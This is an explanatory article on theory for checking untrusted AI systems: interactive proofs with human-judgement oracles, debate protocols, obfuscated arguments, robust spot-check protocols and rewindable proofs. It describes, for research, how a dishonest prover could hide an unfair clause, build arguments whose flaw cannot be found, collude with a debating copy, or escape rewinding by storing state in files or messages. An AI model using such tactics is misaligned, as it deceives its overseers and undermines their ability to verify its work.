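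The hard problem is to decide whether O answers yes to an odd number of the $2^n$ questions that are n bits long. An algorithm with little memory can ask every question and keep track only of whether the number of yes answers so far is odd. A verifier doesn't have time for this. If n is 100, it might ask a million questions out of about $10^{30}$, so there are questions it almost never asks.

Suppose the true count is odd, and someone reverses O's answer to one of those rarely asked questions, making the count even. A dishonest prover can still hold the conversation an honest prover would have held before the change, and the verifier will notice only if it asks that one question. So if the verifier nearly always accepted the claim that the count is odd when it was true, it will still nearly always accept that claim now that it is false.

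Chang and colleagues extended the result to proofs with several isolated provers. They also showed that, with a random oracle, a single prover can't even prove every claim in coNP, the class of claims that a short certificate can disprove when they are false. An example of a claim in this class is "no input makes this program do something unacceptable", where a person decides what is unacceptable.

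Human judgement has far more structure than coin tosses, so these results don't show that it is equally hard to check. Some theorists had conjectured that whatever holds for nearly all random oracles also holds with no oracle. Chang and colleagues' result refuted this, since Shamir had already proved that IP = PSPACE without an oracle. Random oracles are a poor guide to what a verifier can do when it has access to the code, but they show what can go wrong when a protocol can't use any information about how the answers are produced.

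### The relativisation heuristic

UK AISI's alignment team proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can rewrite a person as a polynomial. Chen and colleagues also cite this rule. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

The rule changes which provers a polynomial-time verifier needs. The largest of the three classes compared is RE, which contains the semi-decidable problems, such as the halting problem.

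| Class | Provers that suffice without an oracle | Provers that suffice with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one | two that compete |
| NEXP | two that can't communicate | two that compete, each of which must answer questions without seeing its earlier answers |
| RE | two that share entangled quantum particles | two that compete and can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

Competition helps in the first row because two opponents can play the two sides of a PSPACE problem, as Black and White do in Go, without anyone turning the game into algebra.

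Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, found a limit on how little of such a debate the judge can read. If the judge may read the whole transcript, debate reaches PSPACE with every oracle. Without an oracle, a judge who tosses coins can reach PSPACE by reading only a fixed number of bits. But with a random oracle, a judge who reads only about $n^k$ bits, for some fixed k, can't even decide every problem in NP. The hard cases use questions to the oracle that are $n^{2k}$ bits long, so the judge can't read even one in full.

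The UK AISI team limits its rule to cases where the verifier is a person or something similarly hard to formalise. Other techniques may work when a stronger verifier is available. The team would welcome a counterexample to the rule, because proofs that don't relativise often use more powerful methods. Relativising also isn't enough to make a result useful, because giving the prover and the verifier the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but ignores the limits of the AI's intuition.

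### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that this problem remains even for cryptographic arguments, which only have to withstand provers with limited computing power. With a random oracle, for some computations of t steps, the number of questions the verifier asks must grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds.

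In the hard problem, the output depends on about t answers, and changing any one of them can reverse it. The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but, whenever the program queries one answer whose change would reverse the output, substitutes the opposite answer. The resulting argument is exactly what an honest prover would have produced if that answer had been different. Producing it takes no more computing power than producing an honest argument, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't prevent this.

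Suppose one of the contract's 5,000 clauses is unfair, and the prover treats it as fair. A verifier must ask a lawyer about 3,334 random clauses to have a two-thirds chance of finding it, and about all 5,000 to be certain. Barbara and colleagues also proved that for some problems with certificates, the argument can't be much shorter than the certificate, so the prover can't save the verifier much reading time either.

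*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and the prover says that 50 out of 99 are correct and support it. If one of those 50 is wrong, the conclusion changes, so somebody has to check them all. If the prover says 66, the conclusion changes only if at least 17 of them are wrong, and in that case checking a few at random will probably find one. Protocols with a single prover can get round the impossibility in cases like the second, where a few wrong answers make no difference.

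### Which tasks need human judgement?

The impossibility result limits how much a proof can reduce the number of questions to the oracle, but many tasks need few questions. In a contract, software can check the cross-references, definitions and payment sums. If only 40 of the 5,000 clauses raise a question of fairness, the prover can list those 40 questions with its predicted answers, and a lawyer who takes 30 seconds over each can check them all in 20 minutes. An ordinary interactive proof can then show that the rest of the computation uses exactly those questions and, given those answers, produces the claimed result.

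In this arrangement, the algebraic methods handle everything except the lawyer's answers. Those methods don't relativise, but they would still save a great deal of work. The heuristic is sound for tasks that need thousands of human judgements, but it is too strict if it leads researchers to ignore algebraic proofs for the parts that need no human judgement.

Some questions put to people could be answered in other ways. An engineer who says that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes is predicting the result of a load test, and a detailed simulation might predict it better. The simulation's code is known, so a verifier can check it with the usual methods. Whether a clause is fair or a summary is misleading depends much more on what people think, and if their judgement is the standard, a simulation can't replace it.

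By contrast, a database has exact contents and is a black box because the verifier has no time to read them. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone with the full table can convert it into a low-degree polynomial, an extension that a lawyer can't provide.

All these protocols assume that the verifier has the program that calls the oracle and lacks only the time to run it. For some tasks, though, nobody knows what to ask. If an AI system proposes an unfamiliar way of making other AI systems safe, researchers may not know what to ask a person to find out whether it works. Chen and colleagues list this case, in which the verifier has no description of the computation, as an open problem.

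### Could a known model stand in for the person?

Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on how many questions a judge must ask, even with an honest AI's help, when an argument divides a claim into smaller claims. The limit applies only if the judge and the AI both treat human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could get below this limit, because someone would have to be able to "read the code" of human judgement.

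Unlike the lawyer, a trained model has code that a verifier can read. An overseer could train a model to imitate the lawyer and use the model's verdicts as the standard. Each oracle gate would then be a known circuit, so sum-check would work again and the relativisation heuristic would no longer apply. The layered protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues would suit this task well, because judging 5,000 clauses in parallel adds hardly any layers. The verifier could read the model's weights once and then confirm that the model approves every clause, without running the model 5,000 times.

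The proof would be about the model's verdicts, so its value depends on how closely they match the lawyer's. Suppose the overseer compares the two on 300 random clauses and finds no disagreement. The rate of disagreement is then probably below 1%, but 1% of a 5,000-clause contract is 50 clauses. A dishonest prover could also choose its clauses deliberately, running the model privately millions of times until it found a harmful clause that passed. The overseer can't prevent this by keeping the model secret, because even an honest prover has to run the model to construct the proof.

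A model may also match a person's first impression but respond differently to argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. The difference matters if the standard is what the lawyer would conclude after hearing both sides.

Chen and colleagues suggest a less drastic approach, in which the oracle stays a black box but belongs to a "learnable" class, meaning that a simple kind of model could learn its answers. A protocol might then use the regularities in a person's judgement without replacing the person. They have a protocol for low-degree polynomials, which they regard as a first step. It is still unknown whether one exists for a broader class of learnable oracles.

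## How does debate reduce the judge's work?

If a contract has 5,000 clauses and a single prover hides the one that is unfair, a lawyer may have to read thousands of clauses to find it. A second prover that gains by exposing the first can point to the unfair clause, so the lawyer has to judge only that one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems with a game of this kind.

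Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses. After training, people can use a system's first answer without holding a debate.

In most later versions of debate, one side, the *proponent*, puts forward an answer, and the other, the *critic*, attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The proponent submits a large change to a program, and the critic objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proponent traces the function step by step. The critic disputes only a step that calls a library, because the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.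 The judge now only has to look up a version number.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. This works only if the critic picks the right line. Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question about people and AI systems, but theorists can work out when it holds for idealised versions of them.

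### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge and, for now, that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With no debaters, H can answer the questions in P. If one debater may make one statement, it serves as a certificate that lets H check answers to any problem in NP. A second statement, from an opponent, helps H further. Suppose the question is which of a million holiday destinations is best, and H can compare any two. The proponent names a destination and the critic tries to name a better one, so the proponent can win only by naming the best.

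With a polynomial number of statements, the condition for a yes answer to a question q is

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, the proponent has a first statement $x_1$ such that, for every reply $x_2$, it has a statement $x_3$, and so on until H accepts. A forced win in Go has the same form. Theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written this way, so the proof that debate can solve all of them is two lines long. An algorithm with polynomial memory can search the whole tree of possible debates, so debate can't go beyond PSPACE, and therefore DEBATE = PSPACE.

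Suppose the proponent in a debate claims that a program with little memory prints "yes" after $2^{100}$ steps. The proponent states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, the proponent must be wrong about at least one half of the computation, and the critic says which. The proponent then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

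If the debate ends at a step that queries an oracle, the judge makes that query. Unlike sum-check, debate only requires the judge to make oracle queries that the computation itself would make, so the proof relativises.

Counting works the same way. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the proponent claims seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The critic picks the second range, which contains only 11 and 13. The proponent now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the critic picks 12 to 15. After two more rounds, the proponent is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge finds that it isn't. For the primes below $2^{400}$, the judge would check 400 additions, one per round, and test one number.

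### Debates about handwritten digits

The only experiment that Irving and colleagues reported used a small neural network as the judge. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels from each image. In the debate, both players saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else of the image and picked the digit that fitted those pixels better.

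| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, if the liar must name a digit first | Honest player's wins, if any wrong guess counts for the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The test was hard on the honest player because, on each image, the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. Even so, the liar won far less often when it had to commit to a digit, because it could no longer change its claim as pixels were revealed.

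The players chose pixels by search instead of learning to debate. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. The experiment supports the idea that opposing sides select better evidence than chance does. But because the players couldn't lie, the judge never had to decide whether a statement was true, which is much of the difficulty in a debate in words.

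### An honest debater with limited time

The critic in the prime-counting debate has to know how many primes each range contains. For numbers below $2^{400}$, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around $2^{200}$ steps. A dishonest proponent can make up a total almost instantly, so with real computers, refuting the lie would be far harder than telling it. The theorem still holds for debaters with unlimited computing power.

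In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider computations that an honest debater can run in T steps, where T is polynomial in the size of the input. The honest side must win using little more time than the computation itself takes.

The first protocol is the halving debate about a program's memory. The second uses *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that can't see its other answers, and the judge needs to read only parts of the transcript. With language models, this just means running the same model again with the earlier messages removed. The table gives the resources each protocol needs, up to constant factors, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses and l is the length of a question to a person.

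| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
| Cross-examination with uncertain answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

(K, which measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers, matters only in the last row.)

In the first two protocols the judge checks a single step, so a person answers at most one question. For the contract with one unfair clause, a lawyer spends 30 seconds instead of almost 42 hours. This saving doesn't contradict the limit on single provers, because the critic does the searching.

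Debate reduces the judge's work by shifting it to the debaters. Each debater must be able to work through the whole contract and predict what the lawyer would say about every clause. If the critic wrongly expects the lawyer to approve the unfair clause, it will never point that clause out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether roughly accurate predictions would be enough.

The protocols also cover cases where the proponent has to come up with the solution. An AI system might propose a research plan, justify each step, and carry it out. The plan and its justification then act as the certificate, and the critic points to the step that a person would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires that a person with enough time could check the entire argument, so it doesn't extend to conclusions that have no such argument of polynomial length.

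### Checking one gate in a million

The human time a debate takes depends on how much the judge reads as well as on how many questions people answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest possible number a problem's *debate query complexity*.

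In this example of cross-examination, a circuit has four gates and the inputs $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$, $x_3=0$ and $x_4=1$. The true output is 1, but the proponent claims it is 0 and has to write down a value for every gate.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Proponent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $x_3$ or $x_4$ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 and gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 3 or $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |

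Gates 3 and 4 have false values, but each follows correctly from the values the proponent gave for its inputs. Only gate 1's value doesn't follow from its inputs, since 1 and 1 should give 1. The critic names gate 1. The judge reads that gate's number, its two inputs and the value the proponent gave it, and rules for the critic.

A proponent making a false claim must either give some gate a value that doesn't follow from its stated inputs or write a 1 at the output gate, contradicting its own claim. This is because if every gate's value followed from its stated inputs, the values in the first layer would be true, then those in the next layer, and so on up to the output. The critic wins by pointing to either error. An honest proponent makes neither, so a critic who accuses one of its gates loses.

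The judge read two bits to learn which of the four gates the critic meant, plus three bits at the gate. For a circuit with s gates, the same method takes

$$\log_2(s)+3$$

bits. A million gates need about 20 bits for the location and three for the check, or 23 in all. A trillion gates need 43, because each doubling of the circuit adds only one bit. In the four-gate example there is no saving, since the judge could have read the four inputs instead.

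No debate protocol can reduce the number of bits the judge reads much further on problems where every part of the input matters. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each location based on the bits already read, has fewer than $2^{10}$ locations it could look at. If the answer can depend on any one of a million input bits, the judge therefore needs to read about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that letting the judge toss coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits if the judge must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

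They also prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input size. The proof in one direction starts with an ordinary debate and its polynomial-time judge. The proponent writes out every gate of that judge's computation, the critic points to an error, and a new judge checks only that gate. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can look at only polynomially many places across all possible debates, so the debaters can leave out the rest, and the advice string can list what the judge does in each case.

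The count assumes that everyone knows the circuit. It leaves out the work of the debaters, who again have unlimited computing power, and any questions to people. If one gate stands for a lawyer's opinion of a clause, 23 bits are enough to find the gate and read its stated value, but the lawyer still has to read the clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, opaque judges and human oracles as open problems.

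Cross-examination also takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computation, because a debater whose copies must all agree is in effect committed to an exponentially long transcript that nobody has to write down. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) classifies other oversight schemes the same way. Training a model to imitate a polynomial-time person reaches only P. Amplification, in which a person answers a question by putting smaller questions to copies of a model, reaches PSPACE, as ordinary debate does. These are lower bounds under perfect play, so the ranking compares what the schemes could do in principle and is little evidence of which one would train a better model.

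### When people's answers vary

People will disagree about whether a scientific study has a clear methodological flaw, so a debate about such a question has to concern probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proponent excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the critic disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it.

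Steps that depend on chance give a dishonest debater another way to cheat, a problem Irving and colleagues left unsolved. If the proponent could choose the outcome of each random step, it could pick outcomes that are plausible individually but very unlikely together, such as a hundred coin flips that all land heads. To prevent this, the doubly-efficient protocol has each side choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part, which is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

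A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The number of questions people must answer grows with K², and K is large for the contract. If the chance that a lawyer approves each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 5,000 clauses are approved falls from 100% to less than 1%. K is about 5,000 here, so K² is about 25 million, far more than the number of clauses.

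Even when K is small, a constant number of human judgements can be too many for any company to collect. With the constants in the published protocol, a judge would need about 20 million answers to settle a dispute over one question when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis would probably show that far fewer answers are enough.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

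In cross-examination, the proponent has to write out the complete argument. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. In a *recursive* debate, the proponent instead splits a claim into a few subclaims, the critic chooses one to dispute, and the proponent splits only that one further. The proponent therefore never has to write out most of the argument.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that when people played this game as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution.

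For example, a proponent might claim that a number N is prime when it is actually the product of two secret 200-digit primes. The proponent divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Both debaters can use a fast primality test to learn that N is composite, so both know that the argument has a flaw. But the critic would have to factor N to choose the right range every time. If it guesses, its chance of reaching the false claim at the bottom is about one in $10^{200}$.

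The proponent produced the argument in a moment, but an honest critic may need an infeasible amount of computation to refute it. A critic with unlimited computing power would find the factor, so this problem is consistent with DEBATE = PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the proponent would have to write out the whole argument, which has about $10^{200}$ lines.

In this case the judge could run the primality test too, but questions are harder when the judge has no such test. The critic can then say only that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could also say about a correct argument. Accepting this objection lets dishonest critics defeat true claims, while rejecting it lets obfuscated lies win.

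### Putting probabilities on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic becomes an *estimator*. It estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and the proponent has to show where those estimates are wrong.

1. The proponent answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The proponent says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
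3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together they imply a probability for the original claim, and the protocol compares this with the estimator's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction that the proponent predicted, it gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
4. The proponent picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

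Suppose the claim is that N is prime, and it is false. The estimator runs the primality test and gives the claim a probability of zero. It then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance. These estimates are consistent with each other. To win, the proponent has to pick the range that contains the factor, because only there is 10% badly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. If it picks any other range, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another split by only one. A flaw that neither side can find therefore no longer helps the proponent.

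An honest proponent can expect to win only if it knows the true answers to its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds if at least five of nine studies support it, and six do. Overturning it takes two reversals, and any two of the six will do. If the two are chosen at random, each of the six studies has a one-third chance of being reversed, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion instead needs all nine studies and all nine support it, reversing any one overturns it. If that one is chosen at random, each study has only a one-ninth chance of being reversed, so ρ is 9.

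If an argument is unstable, the estimator could shift the verdict on the whole claim a long way by changing each of its probabilities slightly, while risking only a small penalty on any one subclaim. If the argument is stable, the estimator faces a larger penalty for doing this. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a late success by the proponent outweighs all its earlier losses. The first preprint defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers corrected this and then joined as authors. The definition given here is from the July 2026 revision.

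Under these conditions, an honest proponent can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of d rounds. Against a suitable estimator, any proponent expects at most that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η. Lying therefore lowers the proponent's expected reward. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so the guarantee against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

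One gap is that mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because a single bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest. Another gap is that the guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

The estimator is a more serious difficulty. The theorem says that a good one exists whose size is at most proportional to

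$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where each of its gates may run the proponent's own program. For nine subclaims, six rounds, ρ = 3 and η = 0.0001, this is more than $10^{18}$ times the input length n. That is only an upper limit, and a trained model might manage with much less. But the proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. It establishes that a suitable estimator exists without giving developers a way to build one, and whether ordinary training finds one is a question for experiments.

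### Letting chance choose the subclaim

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The proponent splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches one that a person can judge directly.

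In the example of the nine studies, the critic picks at random, with equal probability, one of the six that the proponent says support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least two of the six must be misreported, so the critic picks a misreported study with probability at least 1/3. In general, when the proponent is lying, the critic picks a false claim to follow with probability at least $1/\rho$ in each round, so it catches the lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ rounds.

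An argument with six levels and nine subclaims under each claim has $9^6$ = 531,441 claims at the bottom. In a single random debate, the proponent answers 54 subclaims and a human makes one judgement. If each split is like the one above, that debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/729, so about 3,355 debates catch it with 99% probability. Cross-examination would need only one human judgement in total, but both debaters would have to know the answers to all 531,441 bottom-level claims.

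Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the right estimator depends on which proponent it faces, so it is probably harder to train. Li and colleagues also proved that the minimum number of questions to a black-box judge grows as $\rho^d$, as it does in their protocol, so no protocol of this kind can improve much on theirs. When nine subclaims must all be true, ρ is 9, and catching a lie takes at least as much human work as checking everything.

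The false claim about N is of this kind, because every range has to be free of factors. Li and colleagues' critic would win by objecting to the argument, without looking for a factor. The critic would also defeat an honest proponent who argued this way about a real prime. The problem of obfuscated arguments therefore remains wherever a true claim has only delicate arguments that nobody can write out in full.

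### Do the debaters have to be evenly matched?

Chen and colleagues object that debate presumes two models with equal abilities, at least one of which tells the truth. Irving and colleagues had already warned that a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent couldn't refute, so they proposed having a model debate a copy of itself. One copy could still gain an advantage from going first or second, but developers can measure this and correct it, for instance by repeating each debate with the roles reversed.

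The protocols differ in how closely the debaters' abilities must match. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided it can run the computation and predict people's answers. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator may need considerably more computing power than the proponent. Li and colleagues' critic can be much weaker than the proponent because it doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. The objection about equal abilities therefore applies most strongly to the original proposal and to recursive debates in which the critic has to find the flaw.

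Truthfulness is harder to ensure. The theorems show that an honest strategy wins, so a debater that maximises its reward has a reason to adopt one, but they don't show that training will produce such a debater. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both models learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One model then goes back to lying and wins for a while. A debater might also let its copy's lies pass because training has given it some goal other than winning, and then neither would tell the judge about them.

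Li and colleagues' protocol offers a partial solution, because its critic only calculates probabilities and draws a subclaim at random. When the rule for combining subclaims is simple, such as a majority vote, an ordinary program that the judge trusts could replace the second AI system as critic. No debater would then have to be truthful, but the judge would be limited to stable arguments and would need about $\rho^d$ human judgements.

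## Can one untrusted AI be checked without an opponent?

If one unfair clause among 5,000 decides the verdict on a contract, a single prover can hide it, and a verifier without a critic has to ask a lawyer about nearly every clause. But this impossibility result concerns computations in which one answer can reverse the output. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published protocols for computations that tolerate some wrong answers. These protocols need only one prover, which doesn't have to be trusted.

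### Why a robust computation allows spot checks

A computation that consults an oracle is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose a prover claims that more than 4,500 of the 5,000 clauses are fair, when a lawyer would approve only 4,250. Changing 250 answers from no to yes raises the count only to 4,500, which is not enough. The computation is therefore 5%-robust on this contract, and the prover has to lie about at least 251 clauses to make the claim pass.

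If a lawyer judges t clauses chosen at random, the chance of missing every lie is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

For ε = 5%, 90 clauses bring this below 1%. At 30 seconds each, they take 45 minutes instead of almost 42 hours. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a 1%-robust computation needs 459. The number doesn't depend on the size of the computation, so the same 90 would be enough for a contract of five million clauses.

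The definition is stricter when earlier answers determine later questions. Suppose a program first asks whether a document is an employment contract, then asks 4,999 questions that depend on the answer. If a prover lies about the first question and answers the rest truthfully, only one answer in 5,000 is false, but the program has asked the wrong questions and may reach the wrong verdict. A computation like this isn't robust, however many questions it asks.

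Spot checks also leave two gaps. A prover could report every clause truthfully and still announce a total that doesn't follow from those reports. It could also change its answers once it learns which ones the verifier will check. If there are only 5,000 clauses, the prover can close both gaps by sending all its answers in advance for the verifier to count, but the verifier doesn't have time to read a list of billions.

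### The protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi

Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol is for computations whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. It uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. This guarantees less than an ordinary proof, because the verifier is sure to notice an unacceptable list only if it differs in many places from every acceptable one.

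1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity for the claim that this record leads to the stated output. At the end, the verifier knows which entries it needs to read.
3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.
4. The prover shows, using the layered protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, that the computation really does ask those questions at those places.

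If the prover passes steps 3 and 4, the entries it sent almost certainly match the true record. If the stated output is wrong, robustness means that the true record differs from any record that would lead to that output in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the proof of proximity fails with high probability. The prover doesn't have to commit to a record, because the input and the oracle already determine the true one.

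Step 4 fails if a question depends on earlier answers, because working out the question then requires the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The verifier runs one proof of proximity per level, starting at the top. But a computation that produces the questions for the next level may not be robust, even if the whole computation is. The prover could then choose among several slightly false records. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum of each level, long enough that no two records close to the right one have the same checksum.

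A third protocol uses cryptography instead. The prover hashes its record, gives a succinct argument that the hashed record leads to the output, and reveals 2/ε randomly chosen entries. The chance that none of these entries contains a false answer is at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers it.

The fourth protocol needs no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the oracle squares numbers, and the computation queries it at 2 and then 5. The prover encodes the queries as the polynomial G(z) = 3z − 1, since G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5. It encodes the answers as F(z) = (3z − 1)², and commits to both polynomials. The verifier picks a random value, say 10, and queries the oracle at G(10) = 29. The oracle returns 841, which matches F(10).

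To report 26 instead of 25 for the second answer, the prover might use F(z) = 9z² − 5z. This gives 850 at z = 10, so the verifier rejects. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values, so a single question chosen at random from a large range of numbers almost always reveals the false answer. However, the computation never asked about 29, so the oracle must be able to answer questions that have no real counterpart, which is possible for a database converted into a polynomial but not for a lawyer.

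The table compares the four protocols, leaving out logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the extra work needed to reduce the chance of error. Here ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, d the number of levels, D the depth of the circuit and n the length of the input.

| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
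| Robust, questions depend on answers | any prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, with hashing | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | a fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | n | 1 | log n |

The term εℓD is a weakness of the protocols that work against any prover. For a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, it comes to a million steps, so the verifier saves much human time but little or no computing time. A computation that is 1%-robust is also 0.01%-robust, so the verifier could cut the term to 10,000 steps by using the smaller figure, but it would then have to ask people about 100 times as many questions, for example 46,000 instead of 459.

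### Restoring the model to a saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues removed this term without relying on cryptography. Their method uses the fact that an AI system's overseer often controls the computer that the prover runs on, which earlier theorists had no reason to consider. The overseer can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. Guan and colleagues call such a protocol a *rewindable interactive proof*.

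Suppose the verifier wants to test whether three entries in an AI prover's table lie on a straight line. A prover that remembers its first two answers can calculate a third to match. If the verifier restores the prover to the same state before each question, the prover can't use its earlier answers, so it answers as if it had written down the whole table in advance.

For a robust computation, the protocol works as follows:

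1. The model runs the computation and records the value of every gate, including the oracle's answers. It encodes this record so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places. It keeps the encoding, and the verifier saves the model's state.
2. The model proves that the record leads to the claimed output, taking the recorded oracle answers as given.
3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of the oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding, and puts the questions to the real oracle. It accepts only if every answer matches.

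Before reading any part of a text the model has written, the verifier restores the model to its state when it finished writing that text.

The main theorem covers circuits with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, provided the questions to the oracle are short. Again leaving out logarithmic factors, it gives these bounds:

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Verifier's preparation, once per circuit | n + m + S |
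| Verifier's time for each input | n + m + 1/ε |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | 1/ε |
| Honest prover's time | n + m + S + 1/ε |

In one run, the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can restore the model to its starting state and run the protocol again, and 26 runs reduce this probability to less than one in a trillion.

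The preparation takes about as long as reading the whole circuit. A general circuit requires some such step, because two circuits that differ in a single gate can give different outputs. The preparation adds little time per input if the overseer uses the same circuit on many inputs, and it is unnecessary if the circuit has a short description.

Rewinding gives a verifier the same power as questioning two provers that can't communicate, and it is often more efficient. Standard methods can replace the rewinding with a second, isolated prover, but they weaken the guarantee of catching a lie. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the rewindable protocol catches a lie two-thirds of the time, the two-prover version is guaranteed to catch it only one time in 150.

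### What the prover must not remember

The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent that can write files, send messages or call another program could record the questions it has already answered. The overseer would have to restore anything the agent could use to store this record, along with the model, or block access to it during the check. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices.

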